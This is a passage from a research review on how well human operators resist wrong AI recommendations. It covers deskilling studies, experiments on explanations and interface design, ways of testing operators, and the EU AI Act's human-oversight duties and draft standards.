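This objection seems weaker than the one about patients. The average number of adenomas fell by 20%, almost as much as the detection rate, which fell by 21%. The first fall was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies greatly from patient to patient, which makes the estimate less precise. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a 20% fall in those either. But it is still possible that the doctors missed mainly small, less dangerous growths.

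It is also unclear how widespread the decline was. The rate fell at all four centres, but about two-thirds of the decline came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups with unusually high results in one period tend to have lower ones in the next by chance. This could explain why some doctors' results fell more than others', but it explains the fall in the average less easily.

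#### The authors' reply

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may have redirected their attention rather than lost it. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor might spend less effort on finding them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

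Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. They called for rigorous trials with careful attention to control conditions and changes in skill over time. Their reply did not address the missing withdrawal times or the differences between the patients.

### A Norwegian study that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a prospective trial in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

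| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But for the experienced doctors, the adjusted result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. The usual formula for comparing two separate sets of patients gives about 1,376, so each group's result is less certain than they planned for.

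The inexperienced doctors' results are even harder to interpret. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved over that time. That improvement could have hidden any loss of unaided skill caused by the AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors detected no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The Polish conditions are more relevant to overriding, because an operator who has to catch an AI's mistake normally uses that AI every day.

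Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may have improved with practice over the three years, so the AI's effect is hard to isolate.

### Fractions with and without a chatbot

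Random assignment avoids the problem of comparing different patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems. Some could ask a GPT-5 chatbot that had the solution to every problem, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions.

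| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved unaided (AI, no AI) | Skipped (AI, no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If the same happens at work, an operator might still know how to check a file but give up sooner.

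#### The exclusion problem

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But participants with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. After all the exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members (26%) and the AI group only 6 of 191 (3%). The exclusions therefore removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group but left many similar people in the AI group.

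The exclusions could account for the whole 17-point gap. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, the solve rate would have been about 55% in both groups. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the gap is weak evidence.

In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without the chatbot, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% with the chatbot and 12.9% without it, and the gap in solve rates shrank to six percentage points. That smaller gap is a much better estimate of the effect on fractions.

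#### How people used the chatbot

In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used it. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. The non-users outperformed the control group, which had no chatbot, so they were probably unusually able or motivated.

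*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two studies of people who played Connect Four or Othello with an AI assistant. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better without it later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it which move to make tended to play worse (−0.22). These are also correlations, so they do not show that telling people to explain their thinking would help.

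### Logic puzzles and feedback about AI use

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

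All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the high-cost group 1.66 and the low-cost group 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and low-cost groups is weak evidence because it was significant only on a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). Accuracy in the last phase did not differ between the groups, but the low-cost group took longer on each puzzle.

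Wu and colleagues also used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A manager who looks only at operators' results with the AI could overestimate how well they would perform without it.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested ways to limit the loss of skill from using AI. They randomly assigned 704 people to practise fractions under five conditions, then gave everyone six problems to solve alone. After each practice problem, some participants received feedback on how they had used the AI and what that meant for their practice. These participants had about half the odds of asking the AI for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and 1.5 times the odds of solving a problem in the final test. Awarding more points for doing more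 of the work alone had no clear effect on either outcome.

The same experiment gives only weak evidence that the AI did any harm. People who practised without AI solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had the AI but no feedback or special points solved 62%. A simple comparison of these averages gives a 95% interval from about 11 percentage points worse with AI to 5 points better. The assistant gave complete answers only when people explicitly asked for them, and most people never did, which may explain why the gap was smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found.

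### When practice with AI helps

Using AI can also make people better at working without it. Medical students who trained with AI input and then worked without it were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than controls. Students still have much to learn, so they may gain more from seeing an AI's answers than specialists do. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether experts keep their skills after years of AI use.

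Research on calculators also suggests that using a tool need not weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect, since it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

The effect may depend on whether the AI replaces the practice people need. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later exam. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented the loss.

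### Minutes in a laboratory and months in a clinic

The laboratory experiments don't confirm the Polish study, because they measure something different. Liu and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the whole study, and Wu and colleagues' had the AI for 20 minutes, which is too short a time for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI probably did worse because they had practised less than the control group, or because they had less patience once the help was gone. In the logic puzzles, people with AI improved more slowly but did not get worse.

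The Polish endoscopists had no such shortage of practice. If the decline in their results was real, it would reflect a change in the habits of people who were already skilled. The remedy an organisation should choose depends on the cause. Reduced patience might pass within an hour, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their effect lasted that long. A habit of waiting for the AI's prompts could persist for as long as people use the AI, and people whose skills have faded through months of disuse would need retraining.

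No experiment described here randomly assigned skilled professionals to work for months with or without an AI and then tested both groups unaided. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a similar design, a randomised crossover trial in which each doctor would work for one period with the AI and another without it.

### What a regular unaided session could detect

Organisations can check their own staff without waiting for such a trial. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. A benefits office could do both by setting aside an hour each month for reviewers to judge old claims without seeing the AI's score.

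The claims should include some that the AI got wrong, since reviewers will need to catch those errors. Suppose reviewers working alone would avoid 80% of the AI's errors when the AI is introduced, and this falls to 60% over the following year. If 20 reviewers each judge five such claims in a session, the office gets 100 judgements, and comparing the first session with one a year later gives a better than 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 judgements, or three sessions, at the start and again a year later. These figures assume that the judgements are independent. In practice, reviewers tend to get the same difficult claims wrong, so the office would need a wider selection of claims.

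Results for individual reviewers would take far longer. At five claims a month, one reviewer would need about 16 months to make the roughly 80 judgements required for a baseline, and another 16 for the comparison. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist performed only about 34 colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so Budzyń and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individual doctors.

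The office should hold its first sessions before it introduces the AI, because it cannot measure a loss without a starting point. It also needs to keep the difficulty constant, for example by preparing two sets of claims and giving half of the reviewers set A first and set B later, and the other half the reverse. If some reviewers do not yet have the AI, testing them at the same time would help to separate the AI's effects from those of a new benefit rule or a busy winter.

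Reviewers would know they were working without the AI and might concentrate harder than usual. The session would then measure their best performance and could miss the kind of slack searching that Levartovsky and Kopylov describe. Unannounced AI-free days with real cases would be closer to ordinary work but would deprive some people of the AI's help. Monthly practice may also preserve the skill it measures, so, as with the airports' projected weapons, the results apply only while the sessions continue.

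A session without the AI is more informative when the office also inserts wrong recommendations into ordinary work. Suppose deferral resistance on those cases falls from 45% to 34% over a year. If reviewers working alone would still avoid 80% of the AI's errors, as they would have a year earlier, they have become more willing to defer, and the office should look at its targets and at how it presents the score. If they would now avoid only 60%, the loss of skill is large enough to explain the whole fall, and they need practice.

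## Experiments on interface, training and workload

An office can change how much its operators resist deferring to the AI without replacing anyone, for example by adding an explanation to each recommendation or allowing less time per case. Experimenters study such changes by randomly varying one working condition while keeping the AI and the cases the same.

If operators reject more wrong recommendations, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be rejecting more of everything. Suppose operators reject 45% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones, and a new screen design raises these rates to 60% and 8.5%. Their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones (d′) is still about 1.6, and only their willingness to reject (the criterion) has changed. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, operators now catch 15 more errors but also reject about 40 more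 right recommendations.

### Explanations written by a language model

Explanations are a popular safeguard because an operator who sees the AI's reasons might notice a bad one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. They asked 72 experts and 156 other people, mostly students, to pass or fail 48 real entries to a health competition. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations, and those recommendations with written reasons (narratives).

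GPT-4 assessed each entry on five criteria. MIT Solve's staff consider three objective, such as whether the product has reached the prototype stage, and two subjective, such as whether the entry is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement with recommendation alone | Agreement with recommendation and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
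| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the difference between 75% and 54% comes from the recommendation itself, not the narratives. The narratives clearly increased the difference only when GPT-4 failed an entry on subjective grounds. Lane and colleagues point out that these narratives are plausible text, not a record of how the model reached its answer. A screener who finds a narrative convincing has therefore learned little about whether the recommendation is right.

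Agreement doesn't show how often people resisted wrong advice, because these entries had no settled right answer. As a substitute, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the entries separately. Screeners who are better at telling strong entries from weak ones should produce a larger gap between the ratings of the entries they pass and those they fail. The next table gives that gap, calculated from the paper's regression results.

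| What the judges rated | Gap without AI | Gap with recommendation alone | Gap with recommendation and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners separated strong entries from weak ones better with the AI than without it. With the narratives, they rejected less of the AI's advice on subjective failures but did not clearly judge the entries any better. The differences between the last two columns are about the size of their standard errors. With only 48 entries, a few unusual ones could have affected these results.

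Later versions of the study are more critical of the narratives. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), still reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, but warns that narratives may lead screeners to reject promising, unconventional ideas. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the recommendations without narratives improved decisions. There, narratives led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and suppressed "productive overrides". All three versions found that narratives increased compliance without producing better decisions than the recommendation alone, but they differ on whether narratives cancelled the AI's benefit.

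*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations that screen ideas to withhold the AI's reasons. This is sensible for work that resembles the experiment, but the time limit may have affected the result. Screeners had two and a half minutes per entry, and the narratives ran to about 200 words. If each of the five criteria had a narrative that long, reading them all would have taken about four minutes. Decision times hardly differed between the conditions, so any time screeners spent on the narratives probably reduced the time they spent on the entry. An operator with half an hour per file could use the same narrative as a list of claims to check.

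Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Their regression table shows that, for entries GPT-4 failed on objective grounds, more clicking went with fewer passes, and so with fewer overrides, in every condition. The link was weaker with narratives (a coefficient of −0.11) than without AI (−0.39). The table therefore doesn't support their suggestion that people who engaged more deeply were more likely to override GPT-4 on these entries, especially with narratives.

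### Other kinds of explanation

An explanation's effect depends on what it contains. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they could see which features the AI had relied on, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. Deferral resistance therefore fell from 38% to 29% with predicted outcomes.

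Explanations can also make people reject more advice without making better decisions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant features. They suspected gender bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others, so the override rate alone would not show whether decisions had improved.

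Doctors may have similar difficulties. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a Nature Medicine study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin. It suggests that AI explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

An AI can also present evidence and leave the conclusion to the person, an approach that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven. They randomly assigned 290 people in the UK to work without AI or with one of four kinds of help. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words that included misleading clues. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's outputs came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time.

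| Help from the AI | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who saw a recommendation were more inclined to say that a theme was present, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who saw only evidence stayed closer to the standard people used without AI, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only the recommendation.

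This is weaker support for hypothesis-driven design than it first appears. The gap between the evidence group and the plain recommendation group is only 0.10, and each group's comparison with the control has a standard error of about 0.06, so the two designs may not differ in their effect. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, either. Benk and Miller estimate the baseline criterion at 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to report a theme. If about half the puzzles contained one, moving the criterion towards zero would have been an improvement.

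The experiment's d′ measures how well people detected themes rather than the AI's errors, so it doesn't measure deferral resistance. Some of the AI's wrong answers would have been "theme absent", and a person who leans towards "present" resists those more easily. Benk and Miller don't report how often participants rejected wrong recommendations.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) had earlier tested a similar idea, an AI designed to offer evidence for and against each option. Participants who used it also decided no better than people without AI or with other kinds of AI support, and they took longer than people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation.

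### Keeping the advice away from the first decision

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) compared several "protocols" in four medical tasks. The protocols differed in when the AI's advice appeared and who acted on it.

In the traditional protocol, the doctor sees the case and the AI's advice together. In the inhibition protocol, the doctor must record a decision before seeing the advice and can revise that decision afterward. In the displacement protocol, the doctor never sees the advice. If the AI disagrees with the doctor's decision, a second doctor judges the case separately, and the majority decision becomes final.

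Displacement was the most accurate protocol for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), and the traditional protocol was most accurate for electrocardiograms (82%). Having doctors decide first and then showing them the AI's advice was not the most accurate protocol in any of the four tasks, although people often recommend it as a remedy for automation bias.

Displacement is a version of using a hidden recommendation as a safety check. Nobody who makes a judgement sees the recommendation, so nobody can defer to it. But displacement also adds a second doctor in the difficult cases, and that alone could explain much of its advantage. If two doctors and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In practice, they would often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A fairer comparison would give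 the traditional protocol the same extra doctors' time.

Cabitza and colleagues measured accuracy, so their main results do not show how often doctors using the other protocols rejected wrong advice. A hospital that chose displacement would need to measure how often the second doctor independently made the same mistake as the AI.

### Forced reflection and minimum viewing times

Recording a decision first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that forces people to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a direct test of such features cited by Benk and Miller, concluded that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. But a step that makes the AI's advice tedious to accept could do this by making people less willing to accept any of it, including correct recommendations.

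A minimum viewing time, such as an "accept" button that stays grey for 30 seconds, is cruder because it can't make anyone read the file. The experiments above give little reason to expect extra time alone to help. People in Benk and Miller's evidence group spent about two-thirds longer on each puzzle than those given a plain recommendation, but their discrimination was not significantly better. Recchia and colleagues' participants researched each question for about 20 minutes and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

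None of these experiments varied time alone, because the slower groups also had more material to read or a different task. A direct test would show everyone the same files and recommendations, and randomly assign the button to unlock immediately, after 30 seconds or after two minutes. If the delay increased deferral resistance without changing the false rejection rate, it would be justified. At 40 cases a day, a compulsory two-minute wait takes up 80 minutes of each operator's day, although careful operators would have spent much of that time reading anyway.

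### Telling people how the AI fails

In one experiment, people did worse when they were told the AI's error rate. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* summarises this work by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024). More than 600 participants looked for cancer in mammograms prepared for people without medical training. Most had a computer aid that marked suspicious areas and was accurate in 33%, 66% or 83% of cases. The researchers told some of them how accurate it was and left the others to work it out.

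Participants who knew the figure had a lower d′ for detecting cancer. They missed about as many cancers as the others but raised more false alarms, at least with the two less accurate aids. They were also more inclined to answer that cancer was present, but a lower threshold alone would have led them to miss fewer cancers too, so they seem to have been worse at telling whether cancer was present.

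Kunar and colleagues conclude that transparency led people to rely on the aid too much. This is surprising because people knew the aid was wrong two-thirds of the time, and over-reliance would not explain any false alarms on mammograms that the aid had left unmarked. Radiologists might use the figure better than laypeople. Still, the result is a good reason to test such a notice before putting it on every screen.

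Knowing an AI's error rate helps operators judge how often to doubt it, and a more specific warning can help them judge when. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants were told that the AI was right 85% of the time, that it might do well on images people find hard, and that it could miss ones that look easy. This warning was meant to stop them from losing trust after a single bad recommendation. Because participants in general received it, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

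Instructions made Duolingo's proctors more resistant to deferring to the AI, though the proctors may only have become more willing to overrule it in general, without getting better at telling when it was wrong. The best evidence of improvement in that ability comes from Shaw and Nave's third study, which gave participants feedback after every question and paid them for correct answers.

Training on examples of an AI's past failures goes further than any of these measures. Lane and colleagues recommend that evaluators learn to examine AI-written reasons critically, but they didn't test this. All participants received the same short introduction and practised on three entries without AI.

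A good test would give one group practice on the AI's past errors and another the same amount of practice on ordinary cases. Both groups would then judge new cases in which the AI's recommendation was correct, wrong in a way the error training covered, or wrong in some other way. If the training taught people to recognise a pattern, it should help mainly with the errors it covered. If the trained group instead rejected more recommendations of all three kinds, the training would only have made them more suspicious of the AI.

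### Workload

Guides commonly recommend limiting the number of cases per operator, for the plausible reason that tired or hurried people check less. De Freitas and colleagues argue that evaluators rely more on mental shortcuts when they have many ideas to judge, and that generative AI makes this worse by producing many more ideas. This argument is based on earlier research on people, not on a test of whether they reject wrong AI advice.

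In the second half of a session, Lane and colleagues' screeners decided about 25 seconds faster per entry and passed about five percentage points fewer entries. The pass rate fell by about seven points for entries that GPT-4 had failed on subjective grounds, and by about two points, which could be chance, for entries it had recommended passing. These figures include people who were working without AI at the time, so screeners may have become stricter for reasons unrelated to GPT-4. They had also had more practice by then, so the results are only weak evidence that people defer more as they tire.

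The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test with Claude Code is closer to the question, but workload is only one possible explanation for it. To isolate workload, an experimenter would randomly assign operators to, say, 20 or 60 cases a day, with the same share of wrong recommendations. The experimenter would also need to measure the false rejection rate, because hurried operators may stop rejecting anything, which would lower their rejection rates for both wrong and correct recommendations. That would call for a different response from a fall in d′, which would mean that operators were still trying to catch errors but no longer had time to find them.

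### Accountability and rewards

Requiring operators to justify their decisions could raise or lower their criterion for overriding the AI. A report required only after an override discourages overriding, but if operators must also explain acceptances, the extra work no longer favours accepting the recommendation. Having to explain every decision might encourage operators to read the file, or they might learn to copy the AI's reasons into the form.

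In MIT Solve's usual screening process, two people assess each entry independently and meet if they disagree, which is a mild form of accountability. Lane and colleagues analysed each screener's decisions separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether expecting such a meeting makes people more willing to depart from the AI. An office could test this by telling a randomly chosen group of operators that a colleague will discuss a sample of their decisions with them, and drawing that sample from both acceptances and overrides.

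Rewards for catching errors have a different problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend more effort on output that is nearly always right. A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the only incentive to check is a bonus for each error caught, and checking always reveals an error. Checking is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if

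$$\text{bonus per error caught}\geq\frac{\text{cost of checking one case}}{\text{AI's error rate}}.$$

If checking a case takes effort the reviewer values at 50p, the bonus must be at least £5 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, £50 when it is wrong in 1% and £500 when it is wrong in 0.1%. These figures overstate the problem because real reviewers also check cases out of professional pride or concern for the claimant.

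Calibration injection would reduce the bonus needed for each error caught. An office that planted errors in 2% of cases and paid only for catching those would need to pay £25 per catch, however rarely the AI itself made mistakes. It would also have to deduct something for each correct recommendation rejected, or operators could earn the full amount by rejecting everything unread.

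## Tests required or proposed by laws, standards and auditors

Most organisations that test their operators do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring such tests, because it requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But it does not specify how to prove that the oversight works.

### What Article 14 asks for

High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 4, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

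- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A tester can check much of point (d) by opening a case and trying each function. The phrase "in any particular situation" suggests that staff must be able to reject one bad recommendation and keep using the others, which a switch that only turns off the whole AI doesn't allow.

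Point (b) is harder to check because awareness is a state of mind. An operator may define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still accept every wrong recommendation, or may fail the quiz for not knowing the term despite checking every file.

### What providers and deployers owe

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what causes the bias. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office that buys a scoring tool.

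| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Design the system so that overseers can do the things in Article 14(4) | Under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Causes of automation bias it controls | Screen design, presentation of the output, instructions | Workload, staff selection, training, working environment |
| Tests it can most easily run | Checks of the override function, experiments with different screens | Injected cases, withholding tests, withdrawal tests |

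The Act does not assign these tests to anyone, so the last row is an inference from who controls what. VDE, a German engineering association, lists other duties that Article 26 places on deployers, including suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make their staff aware of it, because Article 14 helps determine which competence and training are "necessary". This seems sensible, since a vendor can warn about automation bias but can't stop an office from setting unrealistic deadlines.

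None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Whether anyone must measure operators' behaviour

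Article 14 doesn't require providers or deployers to count how often operators reject wrong recommendations. A provider might therefore put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this and think it would fall short of the law. They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that a provider makes this requirement meaningless if it never assesses whether its awareness measures work.

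They read the Act as implying some kind of assessment, but it gives no method, sample size or pass mark, and no court can settle the question until the duties apply. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposed compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks a high-risk system must pass. It also recommended against using a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. Article 14 contains no such requirement.

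Proving a violation afterwards would also be difficult. A court case usually concerns one decision or a few, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They conclude that, for now, the only practical evidence is testimony from an expert who has reviewed the working conditions and records, including the time stamps of decisions.

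An expert who has only time stamps faces the problems that affect all override records. Results from injected cases would be better evidence, but the law gives organisations little reason to collect them. If a bank tests its staff and finds that they reject only half of the AI's errors, a regulator could use the results against it. Compulsory testing would remove the advantage that banks gain by not testing.

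Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that make people reject too many recommendations, for example by constantly expressing doubt about the output. A compulsory test that counted only wrong recommendations would create the same incentive. With such systems, deferral resistance would rise, but the false rejection rate might rise too, which would harm customers whose correct approvals staff overturned.

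The provider and deployer may disagree about which recommendations are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers its results fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the result fails the provider's test. But the deployer's overseer has to follow EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, and may reasonably judge the selection fair.

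#### Decisions that escape Article 14, and decisions that remain automated

Some systems avoid these duties because Article 6(3) lets a provider decide through self-assessment that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead people to follow such a system anyway, and that it is unclear how to prove that it didn't influence them. A withholding test could provide evidence, but the self-assessment doesn't require one.

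Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act also may not make a decision human under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met all their duties under the AI Act. Measurements of how much a recommendation influences people's decisions would be useful evidence in such a case, although the Court set no percentage at which influence becomes decisive.

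### A draft standard with a clause on testing

Technical standards may eventually determine how much testing takes place. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. Once a harmonised standard is listed in the Official Journal of the EU, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Human oversight is the subject of prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents list from Germany's standards body, includes these headings:

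| Clause | Heading |
|---|---|
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict |
| 5.5.1 | Awareness of automation bias |
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias |
| 5.7.2–5.7.4 | Disregard; Override; Reverse |
| 5.7.5 | Safe state transition |
| 5.8.3 | Manual reviewer independence mechanisms |

Clause 5.5.2 separates testing for automation bias from awareness of it. The heading doesn't specify who must run the test, how many people must take part or what result is acceptable. The clause and the ones before and after it all start on page 21 of the draft, so it takes up less than a page, which is enough to require a test but leaves little room to describe one.

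According to the scope statement on the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI in Britain, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A vendor's test on its own premises could show whether the screen design encourages people to defer to the AI, but not what happens under each customer's targets and caseloads.

The draft's heading on reviewer independence is in its part on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. How much a second reviewer helps depends on that separation. If each reviewer accepts 30% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 9%, compared with 30% if the second always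 copies the first.

A tester could check this with 200 planted wrong matches. If two reviewers each accepted 30% of them independently, both would accept about 18 of the same matches. If both accept 45, the second may be copying the first, or some pairs of faces may be hard for everyone to tell apart. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second in a random half of the cases would help distinguish these explanations.

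#### Status of the draft

According to DIN, the public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026. At that date the draft gave no presumption of conformity. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the responsible working group has to resolve the comments after an enquiry, so the clauses may still change. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which leaves less than three months after the end of the enquiry.

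Older guides may send readers to the wrong document, because in late 2025 human oversight was still due to appear in Part 1 of the same framework. The May 2026 draft of that part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is titled only "Logging". A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, was under enquiry until 16 February 2026. It is titled as guidance, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

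### Checklists and experiments

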